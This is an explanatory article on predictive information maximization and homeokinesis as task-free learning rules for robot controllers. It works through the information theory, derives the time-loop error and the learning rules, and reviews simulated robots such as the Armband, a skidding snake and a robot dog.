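# Predictive Information Maximization and Homeokinesis in Robots: Goal-Like Behavior Without a Task

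## What is predictive information, and what does "goal-free" mean here?

Predictive information maximization and homeokinesis are two principles for making a robot move and explore without giving it a task. Under either principle, a learning rule keeps changing the connections between the robot's sensors and motors while the robot runs. The rule uses only the sensor readings, and it favors behavior that keeps them varied but predictable. It does not depend on whether the robot gets anywhere or does anything useful.

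One robot of this kind is the Armband, a simulated ring of segments with 18 joints. Each joint has a motor, a sensor that measures the joint's position, and a single artificial neuron that turns the measurement into a motor command. The neurons are not connected to one another, and the motors are too weak to keep the ring round, so it sags under its own weight. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, put this robot on a flat surface with a learning rule derived from predictive information. It began to roll, climbed over an obstacle, and reversed direction when it ran into a wall. They attribute the reversal to the learning rule rather than to a bounce. When they switched off the rule and left the connections unchanged, the robot stopped, and when they switched the rule back on, it started moving again.

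The Armband has no camera and no distance sensor. A wall affects its neurons only by stopping some joints from reaching the positions the motors are driving them toward. Even so, it is hard to watch such a robot without seeing purpose in it. *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) describes videos of similar simulations as showing "apparent exploratory, playful, and open-ended behavior", where "apparent" limits the claim to how the behavior looks.

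### The sensorimotor loop

In the sensorimotor loop, a robot's sensor readings determine its actions, its actions change its body and surroundings, and these determine its next readings. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, draw this loop as a causal graph with four kinds of variable: the world, the sensor signals, the controller state and the motor signals. Their "world" includes the robot's body, because the controller has access to the body only through the sensors.

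The controller is the part that turns readings into actions. In the robots of Martius and colleagues it is a single layer of neurons,

$$a = \tanh(Cs + h),$$

where $s$ is the list of current sensor readings, $a$ the list of motor commands, $C$ a table of connection strengths and $h$ a list of offsets, one for each neuron. The function tanh squeezes every command into the range from −1 to 1. This controller has no memory: the same readings produce the same commands for as long as $C$ and $h$ stay fixed. That is the usual case. Chen and Prokopenko (2025), in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, remark that researchers have applied predictive information maximization to memoryless agents, though an extension to agents with memory looks possible.

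Alongside the controller runs a forward model, a learned predictor of the next reading from the current reading and action. Here it is about as simple as a predictor can be:

$$\hat{s}' = Va + Ts + b.$$

After every step, the robot compares the prediction $\hat{s}'$ with the actual reading and adjusts $V$, $T$ and $b$ to reduce the error. A linear formula can't describe a tumbling body for long, so Martius and colleagues set the learning rate high so that the model continually adapts to whatever the robot is doing.

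The forward model is updated solely to reduce prediction error. If the controller were updated for the same purpose, the robot could minimize the error by lying still, because a reading that never changes is the easiest to predict. The controller therefore needs to optimize a different quantity.

### Entropy and mutual information

That quantity comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty with entropy. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the entropy in bits is

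$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who already knows $Y$. Mutual information is the difference between the two,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

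or in words, how much knowledge of $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. Crutchfield and Feldman, in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, note that it can be zero for two quite different reasons. $X$ and $Y$ may be independent, so that neither carries any news of the other. Or one of them may never vary, and then there is no uncertainty to reduce. Both reasons matter for robots.

### Predictive information

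Predictive information (PI) is the mutual information between the past and the future of a stream of sensor readings:

$$\mathrm{PI} = I(S_{\text{past}};S_{\text{future}}) = H(S_{\text{future}}) - H(S_{\text{future}} \mid S_{\text{past}}).$$

Almost nobody can compute this for a real robot, because it involves the probabilities of whole histories. Most of the experiments use one-step PI instead, which looks only at the current reading $S$ and the next reading $S'$:

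$$I(S';S) = H(S') - H(S' \mid S).$$

The first term rewards variety and is largest when the readings spread evenly over all the values the sensor can take. The second term penalizes unpredictability and is zero when the current reading determines the next one. Zahedi and colleagues call the first term "diversity" and the second "compliance", because a robot with predictable readings has to act in line with the constraints of its body and surroundings.

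Mutual information is symmetric, so predictive information also measures how well earlier readings can be reconstructed from later ones, although its name mentions only prediction. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby emphasize this symmetry in *Predictability, complexity and learning*.

Predictive information is older than its use in robotics and has had several names. The longer an observer watches a sequence of symbols, the less uncertain the next symbol becomes, until the uncertainty levels off at the entropy rate. Some sequences reach this level at once and others only after a long time. According to *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008), Peter Grassberger was the first to notice, in 1986, that a slow approach is a sign of complexity. His "effective measure complexity" is the total uncertainty above the entropy rate, summed over every length of observation.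 Zahedi and colleagues credit another name, "excess entropy", to James Crutchfield and Karl Young, and *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) also lists "stored information" and "complexity". Crutchfield and Feldman prove that this sum equals the mutual information between past and future, provided the limit exists.

The term "predictive information" comes from physics and learning theory. Bialek and Tishby set out the idea in *Predictive Information* (1999). A fuller 2001 paper with Nemenman showed that most of what an observer collects is useless for prediction. The entropy of a recording grows in proportion to its length, while its predictive information grows more slowly, so the predictive share of the data shrinks toward zero.

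### Four streams of zeros and ones

The arithmetic is easiest to see with a sensor that has only two possible readings. The values below are averages over a long recording, in bits.

| Stream | Example | Variety $H(S')$ | Unpredictability $H(S' \mid S)$ | One-step PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 00000000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent fair coin flips | 01101000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict alternation | 01010101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
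| Repeats its last value with probability 0.9 | 00000011 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The constant stream and the coin flips both have zero predictive information. The next reading in the constant stream is never in doubt, leaving no uncertainty for past readings to reduce. The coin flips vary as much as a binary sensor allows, but no flip helps predict the next. A motionless robot would therefore score as low as a robot with random motor commands and unrelated successive readings.

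In the last row, zeros and ones are equally common over a long recording, which gives 1 bit of variety. Given the current value, the next one is as uncertain as a toss of the nine-in-ten coin (0.47 bits), so the PI is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the repeat probability rises to 0.99, the PI rises to about 0.92 bits. The stream then switches only once in a hundred steps on average, so most short stretches look exactly like the constant stream, which has a PI of zero. The PI therefore depends on the length of the stretch used to calculate it, which matters a great deal for a robot whose behavior keeps changing. Martius and colleagues use a version computed in a short moving window, called time-local predictive information.

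Strict alternation has a one-step PI of 1 bit, the highest possible for a binary stream, even though it is about the simplest pattern after a constant one. In a periodic stream, the past provides information only about the phase, the current place in the cycle. Crutchfield and Feldman give the general result that a stream that repeats every $p$ steps has a PI of $\log_2 p$ bits, whatever the pattern within the cycle, so a period of 16 gives 4 bits. High PI therefore doesn't imply that a behavior is intricate or clever, and a robot that rocks steadily back and forth may score well.

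This fits poorly with the standard motivation for using PI in robots. Martius and colleagues cite Bialek and colleagues for the view that PI is the most natural complexity measure for a time series. But the uniqueness argument in that work concerns the part of PI that grows without limit as the observation gets longer, as happens when there is always more to learn about the source. A periodic stream has no such part. One-step PI has none either when the sensor has a finite number of distinct readings, because it can't exceed the logarithm of that number. The argument therefore supports PI as a general measure of complexity much better than it supports having robots maximize one-step PI.

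### When one step is enough

All four streams in the table are Markov processes, which means that given the current value, earlier values don't improve the prediction of the next one. Bialek and colleagues show that one-step PI and full PI are equal for a Markov process.

For other streams, one-step PI can be zero even when the full PI is not. Take the pattern 0011, repeated forever. After a 0, the next value is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the same holds after a 1, so one-step PI is zero, as it would be for coin flips. But the last two values determine the rest of the stream, and since the period is 4, the full PI is 2 bits. If the sensor reports its previous value together with the current one, one-step PI also rises to 2 bits. One-step PI therefore depends on which sensors the designer has installed.

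Martius and colleagues concede that real sensor streams are rarely Markov processes. They still define one-step predictive information as the quantity their robots should increase, but they don't treat it as an estimate of the full predictive information.

A joint angle varies continuously, so measuring its entropy by counting requires dividing its range into bins. In *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, Martius and Olbrich (2015) work out how the measured PI depends on bin size. With noise, PI settles to a finite value as the bins get finer. Without noise, it grows indefinitely: each halving of the bin size adds about $D$ bits, where $D$ is the dimension of the motion, roughly the number of independent quantities that describe it. In steady walking, all the joints follow a single rhythm and $D$ can be as low as 1. A rule that found the global maximum of PI would make $D$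 as large as possible, which is the opposite of a coordinated gait. Martius and Olbrich acknowledge this contradiction, which the learning rules avoid in practice because they only increase a local approximation of PI, starting from the robot's current state.

### Three senses of "goal"

Martius and colleagues call their subject "goal-free exploration". In the same paper, they ask whether a robot can develop skills "driven by the sole objective to gain more and more information". Whether these phrases conflict depends on which of at least three meanings of "goal" is used.

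A goal can be a task that a designer sets. Martius and Olbrich define a task as "a specific desired target behavior such as walking or reaching". The Armband itself has been on both sides of this line. In other work, researchers evolved controllers for it over many generations, with a fitness function written to make it roll in a given direction, and that robot had a task. Under the PI rule nothing scores rolling, and nobody asked for the reversal at the wall. (The designers still chose the body, the sensors and the strength of the motors, all of which shape what the robot does.)

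A goal can also be an outcome that the system represents internally, such as a stored location or posture that it compares with its present state to choose its next action. These robots represent no such outcome. Nothing in the Armband, for example, encodes getting over the obstacle or away from the wall. The controller maps present readings to present commands. The forward model predicts only one step ahead, and only the learning rule uses it; the robot never uses it to compare possible actions. The closest exception is the motor command, which sets a target angle that the motor drives the joint toward, but each target lasts one step and applies to one joint.

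Finally, a goal can be a quantity that the learning rule increases, and the robots plainly have such a quantity. Zahedi and colleagues call it an intrinsic reward if it does not depend on a task and uses only signals available inside the agent, whereas an external reward may use facts that the agent can't sense. Chen and Prokopenko go further, describing an "intrinsic utility", a benefit that the system gains from its own organization. It isn't obvious that a quantity benefits a robot merely because a rule tends to raise it. At each step, the rule of Martius and colleagues computes only the direction in which to change the connections, not the quantity itself. The label "goal-free" leaves open whether following such a rule amounts to having a goal.

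## What is homeokinesis, and why does it make a robot move?

Ralf Der and his colleagues worked on homeokinesis before they turned to predictive information. Der, Steinmetz and Pasemann introduced the principle in 1999, and Der developed it in a 2001 paper on how robots acquire behavior suited to their situation. In *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity*, a paper for a 2002 workshop in Bristol, Der and Liebscher derived learning rules from the principle and ran them on small wheeled robots. *The Playful Machine* (Der and Martius, 2011) combines the theory with nearly 30 experiments that readers can run in a simulator.

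The name echoes homeostasis, in which a living body keeps quantities such as its temperature near fixed values by counteracting disturbances. A homeostatic robot acts when something pushes it out of balance, and otherwise has no reason to move. Der and Martius illustrate the problem with robots in a paradise where electricity is unlimited and there is nothing to accomplish. Such robots would usually do nothing, which Rolf Pfeifer calls the "lazy robot" effect in his foreword to their book.

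Homeokinesis also regulates a robot toward a preferred condition, but that condition is a way of moving in which small changes at the sensors have large effects that the forward model can still predict.

### Why minimizing prediction error leads to rest

A controller that learns only to reduce the forward model's prediction error can produce interesting behavior if something else keeps the robot moving. Der and Liebscher showed this with a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with eight infrared distance sensors. Their forward model always predicted that the sensor readings would stay the same, so the prediction error was the squared change in the readings from one step to the next. The robot drove forward at a constant speed, and a single neuron controlled how fast it turned.

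When a trainer held a table-tennis ball in front of the robot, it learned within about 40 steps to keep the ball between its front sensors. It also did this with one front sensor damaged. When the trainer repeatedly started it at a suitable angle to a wall, it learned to drive alongside the wall. The rule requires only that the infrared readings stay nearly constant, and both behaviors keep them that way.

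But the researchers had supplied the forward speed themselves. If the rule had controlled the speed too, the robot could have kept its readings constant by stopping. Der concludes more generally in *Homeokinesis* that a predictive model leads to activity only if the robot gets a drive from outside.

Steady movement can be as predictable as rest, since a wheel that turns steadily on smooth ground also gives a constant reading. Martius, Der and Herrmann (2014) write in *Robot Learning by Guided Self-Organization* that minimizing prediction error stabilizes the robot, typically in some simple behavior and possibly at rest. But movement brings slip, friction and collisions, which can add to the error. Once the robot has stopped, nothing in the rule makes it start again.

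### Deriving the time-loop error

The time-loop error is the prediction error expressed as the change to the earlier reading that would have made the prediction exact.

To calculate it, first combine the controller and the forward model into one function that predicts the next reading directly from the current one:

$$\psi(s) = V\tanh(Cs+h) + Ts + b.$$

The actual next reading is the prediction plus an error $\xi$:

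$$s' = \psi(s) + \xi.$$

Now look for a shift $v$ of the earlier reading for which the prediction would have been right, $\psi(s+v) = s'$. If the shift is small, its effect on the prediction is approximately linear,

$$\psi(s+v) \approx \psi(s) + Lv,$$

where $L$ is the Jacobian of $\psi$. This is a table of sensitivities, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in predicted reading $i$ per unit change in current reading $j$. Setting the two expressions for $s'$ equal gives $Lv \approx \xi$, and therefore

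$$v \approx L^{-1}\xi, \qquad E = |v|^2 \approx \xi^{\top}(LL^{\top})^{-1}\xi.$$

$E$ is the time-loop error. The loop runs forward from $s$ to $s'$ through the real world, then back through the model to $s+v$, the reconstructed earlier reading.

With one sensor, $L$ is a single number and $E = \xi^2/L^2$. The table shows how $E$ changes with the sensitivity $L$ when the prediction error $\xi$ is fixed at 0.1.

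| Sensitivity $L$ | Effect on a small change in one step | Shift $v$ | Time-loop error $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Halves it | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | Preserves it | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Doubles it | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The three cases have the same prediction error, but the time-loop error $E$ is sixteen times smaller in the last row than in the first. This is because in a more sensitive loop, a smaller change in the earlier reading accounts for the same prediction error. Halving the prediction error would also cut $E$ to a quarter.

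Lying still therefore loses its advantage. A resting robot usually has a small prediction error, but its loop is also weak. With $\xi = 0.01$ and $L = 0.05$, the shift is 0.2 and $E$ is 0.04, the same as in the first row, although the prediction error is ten times smaller. Der and Liebscher explain this by time reversal. A disturbance that halves with every step forward doubles with every step backward, so behavior that is stable forward in time has large errors backward in time.

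The argument depends on some noise. If $\xi$ were exactly zero, $E$ would be zero for any nonzero $L$, and a motionless robot would stay motionless. Real sensors are always noisy, and simulations can add noise to the readings.

In the explicit learning rules, the controller's updates follow only the change in $L$ and treat the current $\xi$ as given, although the formula suggests that the controller can reduce $E$ through either better predictions or stronger amplification. It is mainly the forward model that reduces $\xi$. Predictability still affects the controller indirectly, because $\xi^2$ scales each update. When predictions are poor, the connections change quickly and the current behavior soon ends, whereas well-predicted behavior lasts longer. *Videos*, the online collection of the research group Forschungsverbund für Selbstorganisierte Robotik, describes this pattern in a wheeled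 robot in a maze, whose behavior persisted in free space and changed faster after collisions.

### How the neuron's limits stop the growth

Amplification would increase without limit if the neurons were linear. Der and Liebscher analyze the case $s' = cs + \xi$, where $s$ is the robot's speed and the sensitivity is $c$. At every step, the learning rule increases $c$ by an amount proportional to $\xi^2/c^3$. As long as $c$ is below 1, disturbances die out and the robot stays near rest. Once $c$ exceeds 1, disturbances grow and the speed goes to plus or minus infinity. Noise determines the direction, since the equation is the same for both. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking.

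A tanh neuron can't produce an output beyond 1 or −1, so the speed stays finite:

$$s' = \tanh(cs+h) + \xi.$$

If the offset $h$ is zero and $c$ is above 1, the robot has two steady speeds, one forward and one backward. The sensitivity is now $L = c(1-a^2)$, where $a$ is the neuron's output. As $a$ approaches 1, the neuron operates on the flat part of the tanh curve, where a change in input barely affects the output. For example, at $c = 2$ the steady speed is about 96% of the maximum and $L$ is only about 0.17. Increasing $c$ further would make the robot less sensitive and the time-loop error larger.

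The learning rule takes this into account. Apart from a positive factor that contains $\xi^2$, the change in $c$ is

$$\Delta c \propto c - 2c^2sa.$$

The first term strengthens the feedback and the second weakens it as the neuron saturates. They cancel when $2csa = 1$. For a robot at a steady speed with $h$ fixed at zero, this happens at $c \approx 1.19$, not far above the feedback strength at which movement begins, and at about 65% of maximum speed.

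The full rule also changes $h$, always against the current direction of motion, so the robot reverses from time to time. (Martius and colleagues obtained the same kind of oscillation from predictive information, without the matrix inversions that homeokinesis needs.)

This also explains why a robot reverses at obstacles. Der and Liebscher used the rule to control the forward speed of the Khepera and the larger Pioneer robot. When a robot hit something, its wheels no longer turned at the speed the neuron had set. The resulting jump in $\xi$ made $h$ change very fast, and the robot reversed almost immediately. The speed controller's input came from the wheels, so it needed no wall detector and no instruction to avoid walls. Der and Liebscher report that the robots did not get stuck in corners, but they give no count of collisions or escapes.

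### When the loop is nearly singular

With several sensors, the loop may amplify some changes and suppress others. Suppose it doubles changes in one reading and shrinks changes in a second to a tenth, and the prediction error is 0.1 for both. The first reading contributes 0.0025 to $E$ and the second contributes 1. Nearly all of the time-loop error comes from the second reading, where the loop responds most weakly, so learning acts mainly there.

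This can bring neglected parts of the body into play, but it also makes the calculation unreliable when the sensitivity is small. If the sensitivity in some direction is 0.01, a prediction error of 0.1 gives a shift of 10, even though normalized readings run only from −1 to 1. The formula's linear approximation doesn't hold over such a distance. Learning steps also grow roughly as $1/L^3$, so at $L = 0.01$ they are about a million times larger than at $L = 1$. If the sensitivity is exactly zero, $L$ has no inverse, and in general no shift makes the prediction exact.

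Working versions of the algorithm therefore modify the formula. Der and Liebscher replaced the term $1-a^2$ in the denominator with $A-a^2$, where $A$ is greater than 1, so that the term could never reach zero. In most of their experiments, they left out the denominator and saw no qualitative change in learning.

A robot with more sensors than motors has a more basic problem. If the forward model predicts from motor commands alone, there are too few commands to change every reading independently, so $L$ can never be inverted. Martius, Der and Herrmann instead use a pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest shift that brings the linearized prediction as close as possible to the actual reading. These measures don't remove every risk, and Der and Martius include a section on "parameter runaways" in their practical advice.

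### Robots with recorded measurements

In *Discussion and Perspectives*, the closing chapter of their book, Der and Martius (2012) ask whether they have produced controlled activity in robots without giving them a task or goal, and answer "a clear yes". The evidence for that answer varies from robot to robot.

*A Sensor-Based Learning Algorithm for the Self-Organization of Robot Behavior* (Hesse, Martius, Der and colleagues, 2009) describes one of the best-documented cases, a "skidding snake" simulated in a walled arena. The snake is a chain of ten heavy spheres linked by ball-and-socket joints. Only the head is driven, by a force that can point in any direction parallel to the ground, and the body's weight and friction keep the head from dragging it around freely. The controller has two tanh neurons. Its sensors measure only the two components of the head's velocity, so it gets no direct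 information about the tail.

For the first 18,000 steps, about three minutes of simulated time, the velocity readings fluctuated around zero while the controller's sensitivity rose. The controller then began to amplify the body's swaying, and the whole snake started to spin about its center. The spheres rotated so fast that gyroscopic effects held the chain rigid. As the neurons approached saturation, the controller's connections weakened again, as expected from the tanh term. Around step 29,000 the snake hit a wall and slowed, but it later returned to its earlier rotation frequency.

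Recordings of the sensors, motors and connection strengths capture all of these changes, and a frequency analysis shows when the spinning began. But the recordings cover only one run, so they don't show how reliably the spinning appears or how long it usually takes to start.

Another simulated robot is a ball with three internal masses that motors slide along three axes. Its sensors measure how far each axis tilts from the vertical. On level ground, the ball at first only trembled from sensor noise, then started rolling. Martius, Der and Herrmann identify four ways of rolling, one around each internal axis and one around a different axis. In about ten minutes of recorded motor activity, the ball went through all four and returned to two of them, which is direct evidence that the learning rule doesn't settle on the first successful movement.

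They also measured feedback strength in a simulated cricket with twelve motorized joints, using the largest eigenvalue of the linearized loop. This is the factor by which the loop stretches a change along its dominant direction in one step. In theory it should be 1, at the border between damping and amplification. The measured average was about 1.2, close to the 1.19 calculated above for a single neuron. They attribute the difference from 1 to the nonlinearity of the neurons and to effects such as feet striking the ground. The measurement, made with one run at each noise level, supports the claim that learning regulates the strength of the loop. The claim that the cricket explores what its body can do is based on descriptions of jumping and wobbling.

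### Robots known mainly from videos

There is much less data on the more lifelike robots. *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis* (Der, 2008) describes a simulated dog that, like the Armband, senses only its own joint angles. It started at rest, then moved its legs more or less at random. After about an hour it was jumping and sometimes hopping on its hind legs.

Der placed the dog inside three concentric square barriers of increasing height. It crossed the first fairly soon, then spent a long time moving its legs back and forth over the second. After about an hour it was at the outermost barrier, where it eventually swung a hind leg up and climbed out. A large weightless box on its back kept it from falling over.

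Der says that the dog "has no aim of surmounting any barrier" and often turns back, although it is easy to describe it as trying to escape. He does claim that the close contact between legs and barrier makes a crossing more likely. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't count crossings and returns, or compare the dog with one whose legs move at random. Any robot that keeps moving vigorously might eventually get over a low barrier. Der calls his account phenomenological and "far from being conclusive".

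Two simulated humanoids provide a stronger reason for caution. When placed together in a narrow arena, they seemed to wrestle, although they too sensed only their own joint angles. Der attributes this behavior to controllers that react to collisions while keeping the motion predictable. According to the group's video page, the two bodies clung together partly because a fault in the physics engine let them sink into each other after heavy collisions and stick.

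## How does maximizing predictive information change a simple robot's behavior?

A two-wheeled robot is simple enough that its predictive information (PI) can be calculated by hand. In one experiment, researchers simulated such a robot in a rectangular arena with several obstacles. Its sensors measured only how fast its wheels were turning, so it had no direct information about walls or its own position. As in the wheeled robots that Der and Liebscher studied, neurons turned the measured speeds into the next speed commands. The feedback strength, $c$, determined how strongly each command depended on the current speed. By varying $c$, the researchers could compare the PI of different behaviors before introducing any learning rule.

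### The predictive information of a linear loop

Leave out the limits of the neuron at first, and let $x$ be the current wheel speed and $x'$ the next:

$$x' = cx + \xi.$$

The disturbance $\xi$ stands for everything the current speed doesn't predict, such as wheel slip and sensor noise. Suppose it follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and that each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones.

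If $c$ lies between −1 and 1, old disturbances fade and the variance of the speed settles at a constant value $v$. The next reading must have the same variance as the current one, so

$$v = c^2v + \sigma^2, \qquad v = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-c^2}.$$

A Gaussian variable with variance $v$ has an entropy of $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e v)$ bits. That is the first term of the one-step PI. Once the current speed is known, only the disturbance remains uncertain, and the second term is therefore $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. Subtracting gives

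$$I = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{v}{\sigma^2} = -\tfrac12\log_2(1-c^2).$$

| Feedback $c$ | Steps until a disturbance halves | Spread of speeds, in units of $\sigma$ | Variance predicted by the current reading | One-step PI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 25% | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 2.3 | 81% | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7.1 | 98% | 2.83 |

PI grows as the loop becomes less stable. At $c = 0.5$, the robot loses half of every disturbance in one step, so the next speed is mostly new noise. At $c = 0.99$, the speed accumulates disturbances from hundreds of steps. The current reading contains nearly all of them, and the next step adds only one more. The speeds therefore vary more widely, but the uncertainty about the next speed, given the current reading, stays the same.

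The noise level $\sigma$ doesn't appear in the result. Making the disturbances ten times larger adds $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits to both entropies, and these cancel when one entropy is subtracted from the other. Changing the units of speed has no effect for the same reason. Martius and colleagues call this scale invariance and consider it a very favorable property. They also point out that PI is never negative, unlike the entropy of a continuous variable, which can be.

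The drawback of scale invariance is that a robot in the linear loop can have high PI without going anywhere. With $c = 0.9$, PI is 1.20 bits whether the disturbances are so small that nobody can see the robot tremble or large enough to throw it around the arena.

A robot can also have high predictive information (PI) while repeatedly reversing direction. The formula contains only $c^2$, so $c = -0.9$ gives the same 1.20 bits as $c = 0.9$, but the speed then tends to change sign at every step. A rule that increases PI strengthens the robot's initial tendency, whether that is to keep its direction or reverse it.

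### From jitter to fixed motion

At $c = 1$ the formula gives an infinite PI, because disturbances no longer fade and the variance has no limit. The tanh neuron again keeps the speed finite:

$$x' = \tanh(cx) + \xi.$$

Below $c = 1$, the robot only jitters about its starting point.

Above $c = 1$, the robot no longer settles at rest but at one of the forward and backward steady speeds described earlier, which are the nonzero solutions of $x = \tanh(cx)$. At $c = 1.1$, these speeds are about 0.5 and −0.5, half the maximum speed. A change like this in the number or stability of steady states is called a bifurcation.

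Without noise, the robot would settle at one of the two speeds. With noise, whether it stays there depends on how strongly the loop pulls the speed back after a disturbance. For speeds between 0 and 0.5 at $c = 1.1$, one step brings the speed back toward 0.5 by at most 0.019. A short run of small disturbances toward zero can therefore push the speed past zero, and the loop then amplifies motion in the opposite direction. As a result, the robot drives for long stretches in one direction and then the other.

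At $c = 2$, the pull toward the steady speeds reaches 0.27 per step, about fourteen times as much. Moderate noise almost never overcomes it, so the robot keeps moving in whichever direction it first took.

The long sweeps with occasional reversals occur at what researchers call the effective bifurcation point, where the robot holds a direction but small disturbances can still reverse it. This point lies somewhat above $c = 1$ because, just past the mathematical bifurcation, the two steady speeds are so close together and the pull toward them so weak that noise hides them, and the robot moves much as it did just below. How far above 1 the effective point lies depends on the noise level, which therefore matters once the robot has a maximum speed, although it canceled in the linear loop.

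### Where the measured information peaked

The measured mutual information between past and future wheel readings peaked when the robot both explored the arena and responded to its surroundings. Neither the jittering robot nor the one locked into a direction does both. The jittering robot hardly leaves its starting point, and the locked one covers ground quickly only until something blocks it.

The equation shows why the peak should lie a little above $c = 1$. Once the robot has two directions of travel, the current reading predicts both the direction of the next reading and where it falls among the usual speeds for that direction. If the robot drives forward and backward equally often and reverses rarely, direction contributes almost 1 bit. For weak noise, the linear formula gives the contribution from speed, with $c$ replaced by the loop's sensitivity $L$ at the steady speed.

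| Feedback $c$ | Steady speed | Sensitivity $L$ | PI from speed within one direction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

At $c = 1.1$ the total is about 1.8 bits, compared with 1.2 bits at $c = 0.9$, on the other side of the bifurcation. At $c = 2$ the saturated neuron erases nearly every variation in speed within a step, leaving only the bit for direction. Even that bit disappears if the robot never reverses during the recording, since a reading that is always "forward" has no variety. (Very close to $c = 1$ the two directions overlap, and adding the contributions no longer works.)

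The same loss of sensitivity affects collisions. Suppose the robot runs into an obstacle and its wheels slip, turning at a speed of 0.3. At $c = 1.1$ the neuron's next command is about 0.32, so the robot hardly pushes, and a small disturbance can turn it back. At $c = 5$ the next command is about 0.9, so the robot keeps pushing at nearly full power. The collision therefore changes the motion of the sensitive robot ($c = 1.1$) much more than that of the saturated one ($c = 5$), although both have only wheel sensors.

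A regime between order and disorder where small causes have large effects resembles the critical point of a physical system, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetization. However, Chen and Prokopenko caution that maximizing measures such as PI only sometimes produces critical behavior.

High PI and exploration went together in this robot and this arena, but the measurement does not show that they always do. A dull back-and-forth motion can also have high PI, as with the periodic streams described earlier. The result made PI a candidate for a quantity that a robot could increase by itself, if a rule could do so without a long series of measurements.

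### A learning rule that needs no long recording

Measuring PI directly means counting how often each pair of successive readings occurs. With ten bins per sensor, there are 100 possible pairs for one wheel, 10,000 for two wheels, and $10^{36}$ for the 18 joint sensors of the Armband. The robot would also have to keep its connections fixed during the count, then repeat the count with slightly different connections to find out which change raises PI.

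The linear formula removes the need for counting. With PI in nats, $I = -\tfrac12\ln(1-c^2)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dI}{dc} = \frac{c}{1-c^2} = e^{2I}c.$$

Because the factor $e^{2I}$ is always positive, the value of the PI affects only how fast $c$ should change, and the direction of the change depends on $c$ alone. A robot can therefore treat the factor as part of its learning rate and increase its PI without calculating its value. The researchers who simulated the two-wheeled robot found that, for linear and linearized models in general, the dynamics of the loop determine the form of the learning rule and the mutual information changes only the learning rate.

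In a purely linear loop this rule pushes $c$ all the way to 1, where the variance and the PI become infinite. For the tanh neuron, the sensitivity $L$ takes the place of $c$. With the current reading $x$ held fixed and $a = \tanh(cx)$, the slope becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dc} = e^{2I}L\,\frac{dL}{dc} \propto c - 2c^2xa.$$

Apart from the speed of its updates, this is the same rule for $c$ that the time-loop error produced in homeokinesis. With one sensor, the time-loop error is $\xi^2/L^2$ and the linearized PI is $-\tfrac12\ln(1-L^2)$, so a larger $L$ lowers the time-loop error and raises the PI. The prediction error scales each update in homeokinesis, while the factor $e^{2I}$ scales it here.

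PI maximization and homeokinesis differ once there is more than one sensor. Suppose two readings do not influence each other and have equal noise, but the first has a sensitivity of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The slope of the PI with respect to sensitivity is about 47 times steeper for the first reading, while the slope of the time-loop error is 729 times steeper for the second. Unlike homeokinesis, PI maximization therefore mainly reinforces sensitivities that are already high.

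Even with one sensor, the derivation has a gap. A robot at rest with $c$ just below 1 continues to strengthen its feedback and passes through $c = 1$, where the linear formula is infinite. Beyond that point, while the robot is still near rest, $L$ exceeds 1 and the formula is undefined. $L$ falls below 1 again only after the robot has picked up speed. Dropping the factor $e^{2I}$ allows the rule to be applied throughout this region, even though its derivation doesn't hold there.

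The rule also doesn't stop at the highest PI. If the offset $h$ stays at zero, it settles at $c \approx 1.19$, where the speed within one direction contributes 0.47 bits, compared with 0.81 bits at $c = 1.1$. This happens because the rule treats the current reading as fixed, although a stronger connection also makes the robot settle at a higher speed, where the neuron is less sensitive. The rule still reaches the interesting region by following a local slope.

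### Resonance with the body

The tendency to reinforce what is already strong becomes important when a body has its own rhythm. Ay, Der and Prokopenko worked out the linear theory for such cases, deriving exact expressions for the PI of linear systems and explicit learning rules for the controller. The work appeared as a Santa Fe Institute working paper, and the journal version is *Information-driven self-organization* (2011).

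Those rules are Hebbian, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which means that each connection changes according to the product of the activities at its two ends. They are also local, because both activities are available at the connection itself. A network can therefore increase a quantity defined for its whole stream of readings even though no part of it has access to the whole stream. In the one-neuron rule above, the Hebbian term is the product $xa$ of input and output. It has a minus sign, so it weakens the connection when input and output are both strong.

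Oscillation needs at least two variables, such as the position and velocity of a pendulum. In the simplest linear case, each step turns the pair of readings through a fixed angle $\theta$ and multiplies its length by a factor $r$ below 1. The angle sets the frequency and $r$ sets how slowly the oscillation dies away. If both readings receive independent noise of equal strength, the same calculation as before gives

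$$I = -\log_2(1-r^2),$$

twice the value for a single variable. The angle has dropped out. PI favors oscillations that last, but in this idealized case it has no preference among frequencies.

That is consistent with a result Martius and colleagues report from the linear work. In a noisy oscillator, maximizing PI made the controller sweep through the available frequencies. Nothing in the formula above would hold it at any one frequency.

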